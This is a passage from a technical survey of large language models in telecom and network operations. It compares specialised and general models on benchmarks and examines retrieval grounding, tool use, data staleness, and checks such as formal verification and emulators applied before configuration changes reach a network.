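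The first telecom models had an obvious advantage over general ones. Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi and a partner institute built TelecomGPT in mid-2024, and it beat GPT-4 on telecom benchmarks, according to Middle East AI News' *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard* (2026). Tele-LLMs, another early series, were also general models adapted with telecom text. In February 2025, the mobile operators' trade association reported that GPT-4 scored below 75% on TeleQnA, a set of 10,000 multiple-choice questions about telecoms (GSMA, 2025).

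General models then caught up. In October, GSMA (2025) published results from five telecom tests, in which GPT-5 had the highest average, 65.6, while the specialised model TSLAM-18B averaged 49.9. But a model with only 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned by the US operator AT&T, scored highest on one of the tests, TeleLogs. In that test, models are given measurements from simulated 5G faults, based on real network data, and must pick the most likely cause from a list.

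By mid-2026 specialised models led again. In June, a new 27-billion-parameter TelecomGPT-R1 averaged 89.6% on the GSMA leaderboard, the highest score of any model at the time. AT&T's OTel 2.0 took first place in July. Powell reports in *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live* that AT&T built it by further training Google's Gemma 4 31B on 400 billion telecom tokens, and that the top three models were all specialised.

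In *TelecomGPT-R1*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller version with 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the general model Qwen3.5-9B with LoRA on 67,427 examples, then used reinforcement learning with automatic answer checks. This model averaged 82.1% on the leaderboard's seven tests, compared with 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.9% for GPT-5.

| Test | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
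|---|---|---|
| TeleLogs (causes of 5G faults) | 42.0% | 75.0% |
| 3GPP-TSG (classifying standards documents) | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| TeleMath (calculations) | 68.0% | 75.0% |
| srsRANBench (open-source radio software) | 84.7% | 88.7% |
| TeleQnA (telecom knowledge) | 83.5% | 84.3% |
| ORANBench (open radio network standards) | 88.0% | 86.7% |
| TeleTables (tables in standards) | 89.0% | 86.0% |
| Average | 75.2% | 82.1% |

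Reinforcement learning helped most on TeleLogs, which requires several steps of reasoning, and hardly at all on TeleQnA. The table has no scores for the original Qwen3.5-9B, so it does not show how much fine-tuning contributed.

Some of the advantage over general models probably comes from training on problems like those in the tests. Wang and colleagues filtered out leaked test questions, but their fault examples concern low 5G download speeds, the same kind of problem as in TeleLogs. They also taught the model a fixed set of diagnostic rules. In their example, GPT-5.5 chose the wrong cause because it did not check an antenna's tilt against a threshold in those rules. A general model might have found the right cause if its prompt had included the rules, which an operator could easily supply.

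The specialised model has little or no advantage on plain knowledge questions. It scored 84.3% on TeleQnA, while Claude Opus 4.5, an older general model, scored 84.6% in January 2026 in the *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset*. However, scores from different dates may not be comparable. GPT-5 scored 70% on TeleMath in October 2025, but the newer GPT-5.2 scored 39% in January, which suggests that the test or its settings changed.

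The published comparisons also leave out the strongest general models of December 2026. In September, Naresh Chouhan of GSMA warned that leading general models still performed poorly in telecom settings (Pearce, 2026, *Telcos step up to the AI model challenge*). GSMA has a stake in this comparison, since it runs the leaderboard and supplied about 15 billion tokens of data for OTel 2.0. The evidence supports using a specialised model for a narrow, well-defined task, especially if a small one is enough, but it doesn't establish that specialised models are better at network management in general.

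### Do good answers predict correct action?

A model can know the theory and still be poor at diagnosis. The January scores include three models that did equally well on TeleQnA but very differently on TeleLogs:

| Model | TeleQnA | TeleLogs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.2% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 46% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52.2% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.6% | 57% |
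| GPT-5.2 | 83.6% | 75% |

Each TeleLogs score comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 27% and 46%. GPT-5 mini scored far lower than Claude Haiku 4.5 on knowledge but about twice as high on diagnosis.

Models did even worse at writing configurations. In the October 2025 results, GPT-5 scored 82.5 on TeleQnA and 80.0 on TeleLogs but 27.1 on TeleYAML, where models turn a request into settings for a 5G core network. Most models scored between 25 and 30 on TeleYAML, whatever their size. An LLM graded each answer for qualities such as completeness and correctness, so a score of 27 does not mean 27% of the configurations would work.

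The narrow range suggests that something other than ability limited the scores, perhaps too little information about the format the graders expected. In Orange's experiment with 5G orders, models also failed until they received worked examples. If the same problem affected TeleYAML, a few examples in the prompt might help as much as training.

GSMA's *Open Telco Leaderboard Scores* covers 83 models and seven tests, but none of the tests now requires a model to write a configuration. The leaderboard therefore can't show whether training on network data improves that skill. The high averages of TelecomGPT-R1 and OTel 2.0 show that they answer telecom questions well, but not that they can safely change a network. Bilal and colleagues recommend testing whole workflows, including tool use and recovery from errors, instead of relying on questions and answers. The published results from NetConfArena,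 NetAgentBench, Cornetto and FaulT-Bench do not include any telecom model.

Training a model to do well on question tests might make it a worse agent when the network is healthy. Every problem in TeleLogs has a cause to find, as in NIKA, so a model trained on similar problems could learn to report faults that don't exist. Nobody has tested this, but adding examples of healthy networks to the training data would be a sensible precaution.

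### NetArena's fine-tuning experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested how well training carries over to easier or harder tasks. They used NetArena's data-centre planning tasks. For each task, NetArena also generates a correct sequence of actions that a model can learn from.

One study fine-tuned four copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Three copies each learned from one difficulty level, with 800 examples at the easiest level and 600 at each of the two harder ones. The fourth learned from all 2,000 examples. The study then tested every copy on all three levels.

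The copies trained on a single level did well on that level but much worse on the others. For instance, the one trained on the middle level got every task at that level right but failed at the hardest level. Only the copy trained on the mixture was reliable at every level, with more than 96% correct at each. It also had at least two and a half times as many examples as any other copy, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from that of more data.

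A safe answer had to follow the data centre's rules, such as not adding a switch without connections. Training on the mixture produced the best results for correctness. But the copy trained only on the easiest tasks stayed safe most consistently across the levels, so an operator who chose a model by correctness alone would not have picked it.

Safety was also more stable than correctness. The copy trained on the middle level kept a reasonable safety score on the hardest tasks even though its answers were wrong. This may be because the same structural rules apply at every level, while the required actions change.

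The same generator produced the training examples and all the test tasks. The copy trained on the mixture might therefore do much worse on a type of task the generator does not produce. Zhou and colleagues call for tests on new task types and configurations.

### Forgetting and ageing

Training on one field can damage a model's existing skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model fine-tuned on thousands of Huawei configurations might become worse at Cisco commands or at following general instructions. The GSMA leaderboard would not detect much of this, because all its tests concern telecoms. Developers can mix general examples into the training data and retest old skills afterwards.

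In reinforcement learning, developers can also penalise changes that move the model too far from its earlier version. Wang and colleagues found that this helped the model keep the answer formats it had learned during fine-tuning. Its scores on TeleTables and ORANBench still fell slightly, but drops this small could be due to chance.

Network knowledge also goes out of date. When a vendor renames a command, a fine-tuned model may keep writing the old name, and training on many old examples can make that more likely. Developers can retrain the model or replace its LoRA adapter, but then they need to repeat the tests. Giving the model the new manual through retrieval is usually faster.

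### Scarce data

Good training data is hard to find. Powell notes that telecoms has no equivalent of Wikipedia, and Zhou and colleagues point out that experts have spent months building recent benchmarks that have fewer than 300 questions.

The quality of training data can vary widely within a large collection. For the first version of OTel, AT&T, GSMA and several universities gathered about 1.1 million examples. Tavakkoli and colleagues trained separate search models on different parts of the collection and tested them all on the same questions. The best model ranked the right passage first for 71.1% of the questions, and the worst did so for 3.9%. After removing duplicates and poor examples, the team kept 326,767 examples.

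Training on the cleaned data improved all 17 language models, by 3.7 to 10.0 percentage points, and the best answered 88.2% of questions correctly. Each question came with a relevant passage and was drawn from the same collection as the training data, so the gains may not carry over to other material. The collection also includes examples where the passage does not contain the answer, to train models to decline instead of guessing.

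Software or another model can generate synthetic data to fill some gaps. Mekrache built 5G INSTRUCT Forge, which turns 3GPP specifications into training examples, and models trained on these examples beat general ones on telecom tasks. Synthetic faults are easy to generate and have known causes, but they reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote the generator.

Synthetic reasoning can also contain errors, so it needs checks. Wang and colleagues had other models write step-by-step solutions for their training examples. Software repeated the calculations, applied the diagnostic rules and discarded solutions that didn't lead to the known answer. To see whether this helped, they compared three sets of training data:

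| Training data | TeleMath, before and after reinforcement learning | TeleLogs, before and after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without reasoning | 42.2%, not reported | 35.4%, not reported |
| Reasoning from one model, same method for every subject | 72.0%, 65.2% | 59.0%, 72.9% |
| Reasoning from several models, method matched to the subject | 68.0%, 75.0% | 42.0%, 75.0% |

Reasoning from a single model gave better results after fine-tuning but worse final results, so a developer who compared the two only after fine-tuning would have chosen the wrong data. The second and third sets differ in both the number of models and the methods, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the different results.

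For tasks that change a network, developers could apply the same idea to trajectories, the records of an agent's actions and their results. They can replay each trajectory in an emulator and keep only those that solved the problem without breaking anything along the way. The 19-turn NetConfArena run would pass a check of the final state, but training on it would also teach a model to cut off the wrong router temporarily.

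### Confidential data and local models

An operator's own data is often the most useful for training, but it is also the most sensitive. Configurations can reveal addresses, security rules and sometimes passwords, so an operator may not want to send them to an outside company, whether for training or in everyday requests.

An open model that runs on the operator's own computers avoids this. It also gives the operator more control over costs, and a supplier can't suddenly withdraw it. Fierce Network's *GSMA warns telcos against outsourcing AI future to hyperscalers* describes the concern about withdrawal and cites an Nvidia survey in which 89% of telecom companies considered open-source models and software important to their AI strategy.

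Even a model run locally can leak secrets, because models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. One trained on the whole company's configurations could reveal a password to an employee who should not have it. The operator should remove passwords and keys before training and limit who can use the model. Local models also tend to be smaller, and small general models such as qwen3-8B did poorly in NetConfArena. A fine-tuned model of that size might do much better, but an operator would need to test it on configuration tasks before relying on it.

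## What do retrieved documents and live network data fix?

Some facts, such as the payroll servers' current addresses, change too often for training, so developers can put them in the model's input instead. This technique, called grounding, can supply two kinds of information. Reference knowledge comes from manuals, standards and design documents, and changes when someone publishes a new version. Current state consists of the topology (which devices connect to which), the running configurations and the telemetry (measurements that devices send out), and can change within seconds. For example, a manual can explain how an access list works, but checking whether one is attached to the guest interface requires the router's running configuration.

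### From a manual to a command

At a demonstration network in Tokyo in 2025, an engineer had a Cisco Nexus switch with several BGP paths to a destination. The switch used only one of them, and the engineer asked a chatbot which settings were missing. Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, report that the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1 and could search a document store, answered correctly. In shortened form, it recommended:

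```
router bgp 65353
 bestpath as-path multipath-relax
 address-family ipv4 unicast
  maximum-paths 64
```

The last line lets the switch use up to 64 paths at once. The "bestpath" line lets it combine paths that run through different networks. A system that answers such a question from a manual goes through five stages, and each can fail.

Software splits each document into chunks of a few hundred words. If a split falls between the two commands, the search may return only the chunk about "maximum-paths". The model could then leave out the other command, and the switch would keep using one path whenever the alternatives run through different networks. Larger chunks separate fewer commands from their conditions, but they also contain more irrelevant text. *Telco-oRAG* (Bornea, Ayed and colleagues, 2025) compared two chunk sizes on questions about mobile standards, using GPT-3.5 and the same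 total amount of text. Accuracy was 78.4% with 250-token chunks and 77.4% with 500-token chunks. With an older encoder, the gap was three points.

**Indexing.** An encoder turns each chunk into a list of numbers, as in semantic routing. Software stores the list, ideally with labels for the vendor, operating system and version, because chunks about different devices can otherwise look almost identical. A single manual can also cause confusion. The command manual for Huawei's NE40E router has about 14,000 pages, and the same command can have different effects in different modes. In *INTA*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2025) therefore add each page's file path, which identifies the mode, to the text they encode.

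**Ranking.** The software encodes the question in the same way and calculates its similarity to each chunk:

Similarity = (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| × |*c*|)

Here *q* and *c* are the lists of numbers for the question and the chunk. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. This measures closeness of meaning, so the right instructions for the wrong operating system can rank first. On Cisco's IOS XR, the command is "maximum-paths ebgp 64", and a page about it would match the Nexus question very well. The Tokyo chatbot made a similar mistake when an engineer asked for basic commands for a Cisco 8000 router. It gave a configuration for IOS XE, but the router runs IOS XR. A filter on the operating system can exclude such pages, as long as the device's operating system is recorded correctly.

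The software inserts the best few chunks into the model's input. The model may miss a condition if there are too few chunks to include it, or so many that it is hard to find. In Bornea and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell once the chunks exceeded 1,500 tokens, unless the prompt repeated the question after them. Newer models can use much longer inputs, and on Cornetto they almost always did better with all the configuration files than with only the faulty ones.

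When answering, the model may still leave out one of the two commands, or use the syntax it learned in training instead of the syntax in the retrieved document.

### How much retrieval helps

In *TelcoAI*, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of improving these stages one at a time. They put 41 expert-written questions about 3GPP standards to Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a model from 2024. The score is the share of claims in the expert's answer that also appear in the model's.

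| Version of the system | Expert's claims in the answer |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 42% |
| Basic retrieval | 63% |
| + Splits documents by section | 72% |
| + Breaks up and rewords the question | 74% |
| + Adds the larger section around each match | 75% |
| + Searches for exact keywords as well as meaning | 78% |
| + Ranks the results again | 79% |
| + Removes results from the wrong release or document | 82% |
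| + Includes diagrams | 87% |

Basic retrieval produced the largest gain, followed by splitting documents at section boundaries instead of at a fixed length. The size of each gain depends partly on the order in which Ghosh and colleagues added the techniques. The score does not penalise false statements that the model adds to a complete answer, which would matter if the answer were a command. The full system took 11.8 seconds per question, compared with 6.8 for basic retrieval.

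Standards are also hard to search because a clause often refers to another clause by number instead of repeating it. A similarity search can miss the connection because the two clauses may share few words. *DeepSpecs* (Manvattira, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extracts the clause numbers and looks them up directly. In a test on ten specifications, this found 71% of the referenced clauses that a reader would need, while an earlier telecom system based on similarity found 23%. The difference in whole answers was smaller. A judge model preferred GPT-4o's answers with DeepSpecs to its unaided answers in 68.1% of comparisons, and preferred its answers with the earlier system to the unaided ones in 62.5%.

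Retrieval also helps models write configurations. INTA translates router configurations from Nokia's commands to Huawei's. An LLM describes the purpose of each part of the Nokia file, and software uses the description to search Huawei's manuals. DeepSeek-V3 produced 69% of the expected commands without the manuals and 81% with them. The version with manuals also translated the file piece by piece, so retrieval may not account for the whole gain.

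Retrieval can greatly improve small models that run on an operator's own computers. On multiple-choice questions about 3GPP standards, Llama-3-8B scored 78.1% with Bornea and colleagues' retrieval system, while GPT-4 scored 65.0% without retrieval. But writing a configuration is harder than choosing an answer. When Wei and colleagues tried the similar Llama 3.1-8B with INTA, it often failed to produce output that the software could use, and the usable output contained only 42% of the expected commands.

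### What a missed passage costs

Suppose a search finds the needed passage for 80% of questions, and the model answers correctly 95% of the time with the passage and 40% of the time without it. Overall accuracy is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.76 + 0.08 = 84%

Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most:

| Change | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| The model always answers correctly when it has the passage | 88% |
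| The search always finds the passage | 95% |
| A failed search returns a misleading passage, which cuts accuracy from 40% to 10% | 78% |
| The question needs three passages, each with an independent 80% chance of being found | 68% |

In this example, improving the search helps more than improving the model. Questions that span several documents are much harder because the search has to find every relevant passage. In the last row, it finds all three only 0.8³ = 51% of the time.

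A model that declined to answer whenever the passage was missing would be right on 76% of questions, wrong on 4%, and give no answer on 20%. The original model is right more often, but it is wrong on 16%. An engineer about to enter a command would probably prefer the cautious model, but the difficulty is that it would have to detect that the passage was missing.

Retrieval can fail before the system ranks any documents. To save memory, Bornea and colleagues' system predicts which of the 18 series of 3GPP documents are relevant and searches only the five most likely. Those five include the correct series for 88.3% of questions. For the other 11.7%, the system cannot retrieve the document the question was based on, however well it ranks the documents it searches.

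### How current state reaches the model

The simplest way to give a model the network's current state is to write it into the prompt. The Tokyo chatbot received a short text map of the backbone routers and their groups, so it could work out which devices an engineer meant by "the core routers". A map like this becomes outdated when someone changes the cabling.

Tool calls supply fresher data. The chatbot had one tool that listed devices and their operating systems and another that ran a command on a device and returned the output. The model had to write the commands from what it had learned in training. To display IPv6 routes, for example, it needed "show route table inet6.0" on a Juniper router but "show route ipv6 unicast" on IOS XR. Of its 1,427 commands, 213 (14.9%) failed because of syntax errors. Nakamura and Eguchi had disabled configuration changes, so these failures did no damage,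 but they left the model without the requested data. Engineers gave the highest ratings to answers that used both documents and live commands.

An **inventory** is a database, such as the widely used NetBox, that records the devices, addresses and cables a network should have. It can hold facts that routers don't, such as which address block belongs to payroll. The chatbot had no inventory, and it failed when an engineer gave it a device's name and asked which product the device was.

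A **knowledge graph** stores facts as links. It might link the payroll service to the server at 10.50.8.20, that server to the block 10.50.8.0/24, and that block to an access list on the guest interface. Software can follow these links from "payroll" to the access list, even though the list contains only numbers. A similarity search for "payroll" would probably miss the list, just as it misses cross-referenced clauses in a standard. Nakamura and Eguchi mention a system by Abane and colleagues that builds such a graph from device configurations and states, so that a model can work with equipment from different vendors.

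A **network digital twin** is a software replica of a network, regularly updated to match the real one. It can compute facts that nobody has recorded, such as the path guest traffic would take if a link failed, and operators can use it to try out changes. The accuracy of its answers depends on its updates and on how closely it imitates the devices. If a router has a software bug that the replica lacks, the two will behave differently.

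Most networks have too much state for a model to use all of it at once. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025) estimate that a simple switch has over 150 settings and a network of eight such switches has over 1,000. Their system keeps current state and reference documents in separate stores, refreshes the state for each request and retrieves only the relevant parts. They tested it with GPT-4o on a network of four switches, making three attempts at each of 13 requests.

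| What the system used | Correct configurations |
|---|---|
| Syntax checker, no network state | 0% |
| Network state in plain language, no syntax checker | 33% |
| Network state as raw files, syntax checker | 46% |
| Network state in plain language, syntax checker | 77% |

Without network state, GPT-4o invented details for every request. In the plain-language versions, the model first described the relevant state in ordinary sentences. This may have helped because it picked out a few important settings from long files. But a description can leave out a setting that matters, and 13 requests are too few to measure the benefit precisely.

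### Choosing between tools

Several tools may answer the same question at different speeds. In *JAUNT*, Li and Du (2025) propose choosing among them based on both the user's intent and the state of the network. Here "network state" means the delay between the model and its tools, not the condition of a network that the model manages.

JAUNT first shortlists tools whose descriptions match the request. It predicts each tool's delay by combining recent and older measurements. An LLM then chooses a tool based on the request, the predicted delays and a profile of the user, including signs of impatience in the user's wording. The experiment scored a successful choice as

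Satisfaction = *w*₂*Q* − *w*₁ ln(1 + *L*/*L*₀)

where *Q* is a fixed reward for success, *L* is the delay and *L*₀ is a reference delay for the task. The weights *w*₂ and *w*₁ represent how much the user values a correct result and a short wait. If the tool fails, the user gets no reward but still pays the penalty for waiting.

Speed alone was a poor basis for choosing a tool. A version that always chose the fastest tool on the shortlist was only 3% accurate for one simulated user. For two of the four groups of users, though, that version scored slightly higher than JAUNT, whose LLM needed extra time to choose.

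The experiment simulated the users and 28 of the 35 tool servers, and its tasks included flight searches and weather queries, so it provides little evidence about managing routers. A network system would also have to account for how fresh the data is, which Li and Du's formula leaves out. A saved copy of the routing table may arrive sooner than a live reading but be an hour out of date.

### Stale, partial and contradictory data

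The Tokyo chatbot's document store held the configurations of 166 devices from the previous year's event. These are useful examples of how the team sets up its equipment, but an old address may now belong to another device. Labelling each document with its date helps only if the search or the model uses it.

Standards have a similar problem, because each release describes the current rules without explaining what changed. DeepSpecs records the changes between versions and links them to the documents that proposed them. On questions about why a standard had changed, the judge preferred GPT-4o with DeepSpecs to GPT-4o alone in 77.0% of comparisons. It preferred GPT-4o with the older similarity-based system to GPT-4o alone in 59.3%.

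Accurate but incomplete data can support a wrong conclusion. One engineer asked the chatbot whether an address was reachable. The chatbot could test this only by pinging it from a router, and the ping failed because of a routing problem. That result applies only to the path from the router, which may differ from the path from the engineer's laptop. The chatbot also read data from only 69 of the network's roughly 700 devices.

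Models sometimes make up missing information. When a user asked for staff names, which were not in the document store, the chatbot invented them. It also listed nonexistent tickets for one organisation, even though it had a tool for reading real ones. Nakamura and Eguchi could not find the cause.

An agent can also draw a false conclusion by combining readings taken at different times. Suppose router A sends traffic to router B, and then a routing change reverses the direction. If the agent reads A's routing table before the change and B's after it, each router appears to send the traffic to the other, and the agent would report a loop that never existed. Reading both tables again after the network has settled would reveal the mistake.

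When sources contradict each other, the model should report both values, with their sources and times. If the inventory lists payroll at 10.50.8.0/24 but the servers now answer from 10.50.12.0/24, the live reading shows where payroll is, while the inventory may show where it should be. Someone may have forgotten to update the inventory or moved the servers by mistake, and the two addresses alone don't show which. Two records that seem to contradict each other may also describe different devices, because operational information is often, as Bilal and colleagues note, scattered across tools and recorded under inconsistent names.

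### Tools help some models and harm others

A model that can fetch its own data also has to decide what to fetch. Frigo, Saladino and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic SysAdmin*, tested how much this affects accuracy. In June 2026 they published 24,000 runs in which ten models answered questions about six emulated networks of 8 to 15 devices, such as whether two devices were directly connected. The models could read configuration files but not change anything. Each model worked in four setups:

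- **All files:** the model receives every configuration file and answers directly.
- **All files with reasoning:** the model writes an analysis before it answers.
- **Guided retrieval:** the model chooses one of five search strategies, and ordinary software collects the matching files.
- **Planner:** the model chooses which files to read in a loop, and a checking step sends it back if it has too little evidence.

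The table compares some of the other setups with "all files".

| Model | Other setup | Correct with all files | Correct with the other setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (14 billion parameters) | Planner | 43% | 88% |
| Ministral 3 | Guided retrieval | 43% | 71% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Planner | 57% | 79% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9 billion) | Planner | 72% | 83% |
| Qwen 3.5 | All files with reasoning | 72% | 49% |
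| Nemotron 3 Nano (4 billion) | Guided retrieval | 24% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Planner | 34% | 11% |

With the planner, Ministral 3 matched the best result of Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters. Kimi K2.5 and the similarly large GLM-5 scored between 80% and 89% in every setup, so they gained little from the extra software. Llama 3.1 never called a tool in the planner setup and often returned no answer. Nemotron 3 Nano did much better with guided retrieval, probably because the model had to make only one choice. Guided retrieval also used fewer tokens, averaging about 5,700 per question compared with 30,800 for the planner.

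GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 read more files in the planner runs they got wrong than in those they got right. GLM-5 averaged 4.6 files in wrong runs and 2.7 in correct ones, and Kimi K2.5 averaged 8.7 and 5.9. Hard questions probably caused both the extra reading and the errors. Granite 4, a small model from IBM, made six tool calls per run but read almost no configuration files, and it was wrong in 73% of runs. A harness could catch this by rejecting any answer from a run that had not opened a relevant file.

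### Errors that remain when the facts are right

Some questions in this experiment stayed hard even though the configuration files contained the necessary facts. One was to list all the address blocks in use without redundant entries, which requires comparing and combining many addresses. Even in its best setup, Kimi K2.5 answered it correctly 80% of the time and Ministral 3 63%, while most of the small models were below 20%. Capable models almost always correctly identified whether a server let outsiders copy its DNS records, which requires only looking up a setting.

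A model may also fail to break a problem into steps. An engineer in Tokyo asked which links on the core routers ran the routing protocol IS-IS but did not have a maximum packet size of 9,000 bytes. Answering this required listing the IS-IS links and then checking the maximum packet size of each. GPT-4.1 tried to get both with one command per router. Some routers rejected the command and others returned nothing useful, although the data was available on all of them. Nakamura and Eguchi expect that models that reason before acting will do better.

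In other cases the model has the right passage but doesn't follow it. If its training data contained far more examples of IOS XE than of IOS XR, it may write the IOS XE command even with an IOS XR manual in its input. Developers can require the model to quote the line it relies on, and software can check that the line appears in the manual. This catches invented commands but not real ones that the model has misunderstood.

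Such misunderstandings are likely when two vendors use similar terms for different behaviour. Engineers can label links with colours and restrict certain traffic to particular colours. Lin and colleagues point out that if an engineer lists several colours, a Juniper router accepts a link that has any of them, while Cisco's IOS requires all of them. A model translating "red or gold" from Juniper to Cisco could follow the syntax in both manuals correctly and still leave the traffic without a usable path.

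The best version of Lin and colleagues' system still produced wrong configurations 23% of the time. Some assigned inconsistent addresses or skipped a device, and some had access lists that lacked the rules that deny traffic. In the guest Wi-Fi example, a missing "deny" line would leave payroll open to guests even if the model had retrieved the correct address for every server.

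## Which errors can be caught before a change reaches the network?

An engineer can easily overlook a missing "deny" line in an access list, but a program can detect it before the list reaches a router. Operators can run several checks in turn, each of which can catch errors that the earlier ones miss.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and syntax | The configuration and a schema | The device can probably read the configuration | A valid command that does the wrong thing |
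| Policy rules | The configuration and a list of required or forbidden settings | The configuration breaks none of the listed rules | Effects that depend on several devices |
| Formal verification | All the configurations and the stated requirements | Every packet in the verifier's model meets the requirements | Unstated requirements, features missing from the model |
| Emulator trial | All the configurations and a set of tests | Real router software passed the tests | Untested situations, hardware faults |
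| Human review | The change, its purpose and the test results | Someone who knows the network saw no problem | Errors that are hard to spot in a long or convincing proposal |
| Staged rollout | The approved change and a few live devices | The change works there under real traffic | Harm that no measurement reveals |

### Format and policy rules

Lin and colleagues have the model write its configuration in YANG, a structured format that works across vendors. A program can then find missing fields, values of the wrong type and numbers outside the allowed range, but it would not catch access-list rules in the wrong order.

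Other quick checks compare the output with the request. In *Can You Check That?*, Masood and Nofal (2026) look for conditions that every correct answer must meet, though some wrong answers may meet them too. When a model translates a request into formal requirements, their 49-line program tests whether every address and location in the output also appears in the request, and whether the number of rules roughly matches the number of clauses.

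In Masood and Nofal's tests of seven small models, 5.6% of the translations that the system accepted were wrong. The check for templates that summarise log messages was weaker. Between 14% and 30% of the templates it accepted were wrong, because a template that is too general can still match the original message.

Policy rules apply to every change, whatever the operator asked for. For example, a program might reject any configuration that turns off logging. In *Aether*, Auge, Betts and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom that checks, among other things, whether all links allow the same maximum packet size. Such rules work well for individual settings, but whether guests can reach the payroll system depends on the combined routes and access lists of several devices.

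### Formal verification

Batfish translates the configuration files of a whole network into a common model and calculates which routes each router would learn and choose. It uses those routes to work out where each router would send any packet. It does this without running the routers' own software.

An engineer who sends a few test packets learns only about those packets. With 65,536 guest addresses, 256 payroll addresses and 65,536 possible destination ports, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. A verifier groups packets that the network treats alike and checks each group at once, so it can prove that no guest packet reaches payroll. If any do, it returns one as a counterexample. Batfish can also find forwarding loops and compare what is reachable before and after a change.

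In Aether, agents based on GPT-4o read the description of a proposed change, write a test plan and run the tests with Batfish and other tools. Auge and colleagues tried it on eight kinds of change, each with a correct and a faulty version, and on past incidents at a major internet provider. Aether detected all the faulty changes and took six to seven minutes. However, the agents' test plans left out 4–8% of the requirements that experts had listed, and eight kinds of change are too few to establish a low failure rate.

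A proof holds only for the verifier's model of the network. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) cites a survey in which operators' most common reason for not using verifiers was that the tools didn't support features their networks use. Auge and colleagues, for instance, had to add IPv6 support to Batfish. A verifier without IPv6 support would miss the IPv6 gap in the original guest access list.

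A verifier's model of a router can also differ from the real software. When several BGP routes are equally good, a router breaks the tie with a fixed series of comparisons. For one common setup, the routing software FRRouting makes two of these comparisons in the opposite order from the published standard, so a verifier that followed the standard could predict the wrong path.

Protogeros and colleagues propose using coding agents to keep the verifier up to date. An emulator or an existing tool supplies the correct routes for a test network. Software then checks that the verifier's model allows those routes and no others. If the check fails, the agent receives the failed case and changes the verifier's code. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each added three missing features this way, at $19 to $42 per feature.

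The extended verifiers passed all their tests, but new tests had often exposed errors in versions that had passed every earlier test. Passing versions also varied greatly in speed. On a network of 18 routers, one version answered a question about link failures in 0.16 seconds, while another had produced no answer after 20 minutes. Protogeros and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are weaker than a proof, but point out that people validate handwritten verifiers in the same way.

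### Trying the change in an emulator

An emulator runs actual router software instead of relying on a model of it. It can show that a router rejects a command or that two routers fail to connect. But it needs much more computing power than a verifier, and this limits the size of the network it can copy.

The result of an emulator test depends on which software the emulator runs. According to Tseng and colleagues, lightweight emulators are better for repeatable tests, while heavier ones can run the vendors' own systems. For FaulT-Bench, they converted five company networks from Cisco equipment to FRRouting and Linux. Some Cisco commands, including those for access lists, have no exact equivalent there, so an access list that works in the converted network may behave differently on the Cisco router.

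An emulator also tests only one state of the network at a time, so a trial with every link working does not show whether the backup paths work. In a network with 100 links, an operator could switch off each link in turn, but testing every pair would take 4,950 trials, or more than three days at one minute each. Some verifiers avoid this by treating each link's state as an unknown and checking all the combinations together, provided they support the network's features.

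### Returning errors to the model

Many systems send check results back to the model so that it can correct its errors. The model writes a configuration, and a checker tests it. If a test fails, software turns the result into an instruction, and the model tries again. The checks then start over, because a correction can break something else. If the configuration still fails after a set number of attempts, a person takes over.

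*What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (Mondal, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which the researchers pasted messages from configuration checkers into ChatGPT by hand so that GPT-4 could correct its errors. Translating a router's configuration from Cisco's commands to Juniper's took about 20 messages that a program could have generated and 2 that a person had to write. Configuring seven routers so that internet providers could not reach each other through the network took 12 messages that a program could have generated and 2 from a person. Both tasks ended with configurations that passed the checks, although GPT-4 sometimes brought back errors it had already fixed.

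In the second task, a router had to drop any route that carried at least one of several tags. GPT-4 put all the tags into a single rule, which drops only routes that carry all of them. Batfish returned a route with one tag that got through, but GPT-4 could not use this example to fix the rule. A person had to tell it to write a separate rule for each tag. GPT-4 also did better with feedback about one router at a time. When it received a counterexample for the whole network, it kept switching between wrong strategies.

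Later systems run the loop automatically. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome et al., 2026) uses a formal verifier to help a model write access rules for software applications, a task similar to writing access lists. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (Qi, Yu and Huang, 2025) runs each configuration in a virtual network. In contrast, *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (Zilberman, Krief et al., 2026) uses an LLM as the checker. One agent changes the network's configuration and diagram, and another agent, based on the same model, reviews the result.

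| System | Model | Checker | Before or early in the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCedar | GPT-5.5 (low effort) | Formal verifier | 85% of tasks passed | 100% |
| GraphCue | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Virtual network | 54.0% passed within 5 attempts | 88.2% within 20 attempts |
| ReGeNet | GPT-4.1-mini | Same LLM | Average score of 87.3 out of 100 | 88.2 |
| ReGeNet | o4-mini | Same LLM | Average score of 87.6 out of 100 | 87.4 |

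(The early figure for GraphCue is uncertain. Qi and colleagues also report that 36% of the successes came within five attempts, which would be only about 32% of all cases.)

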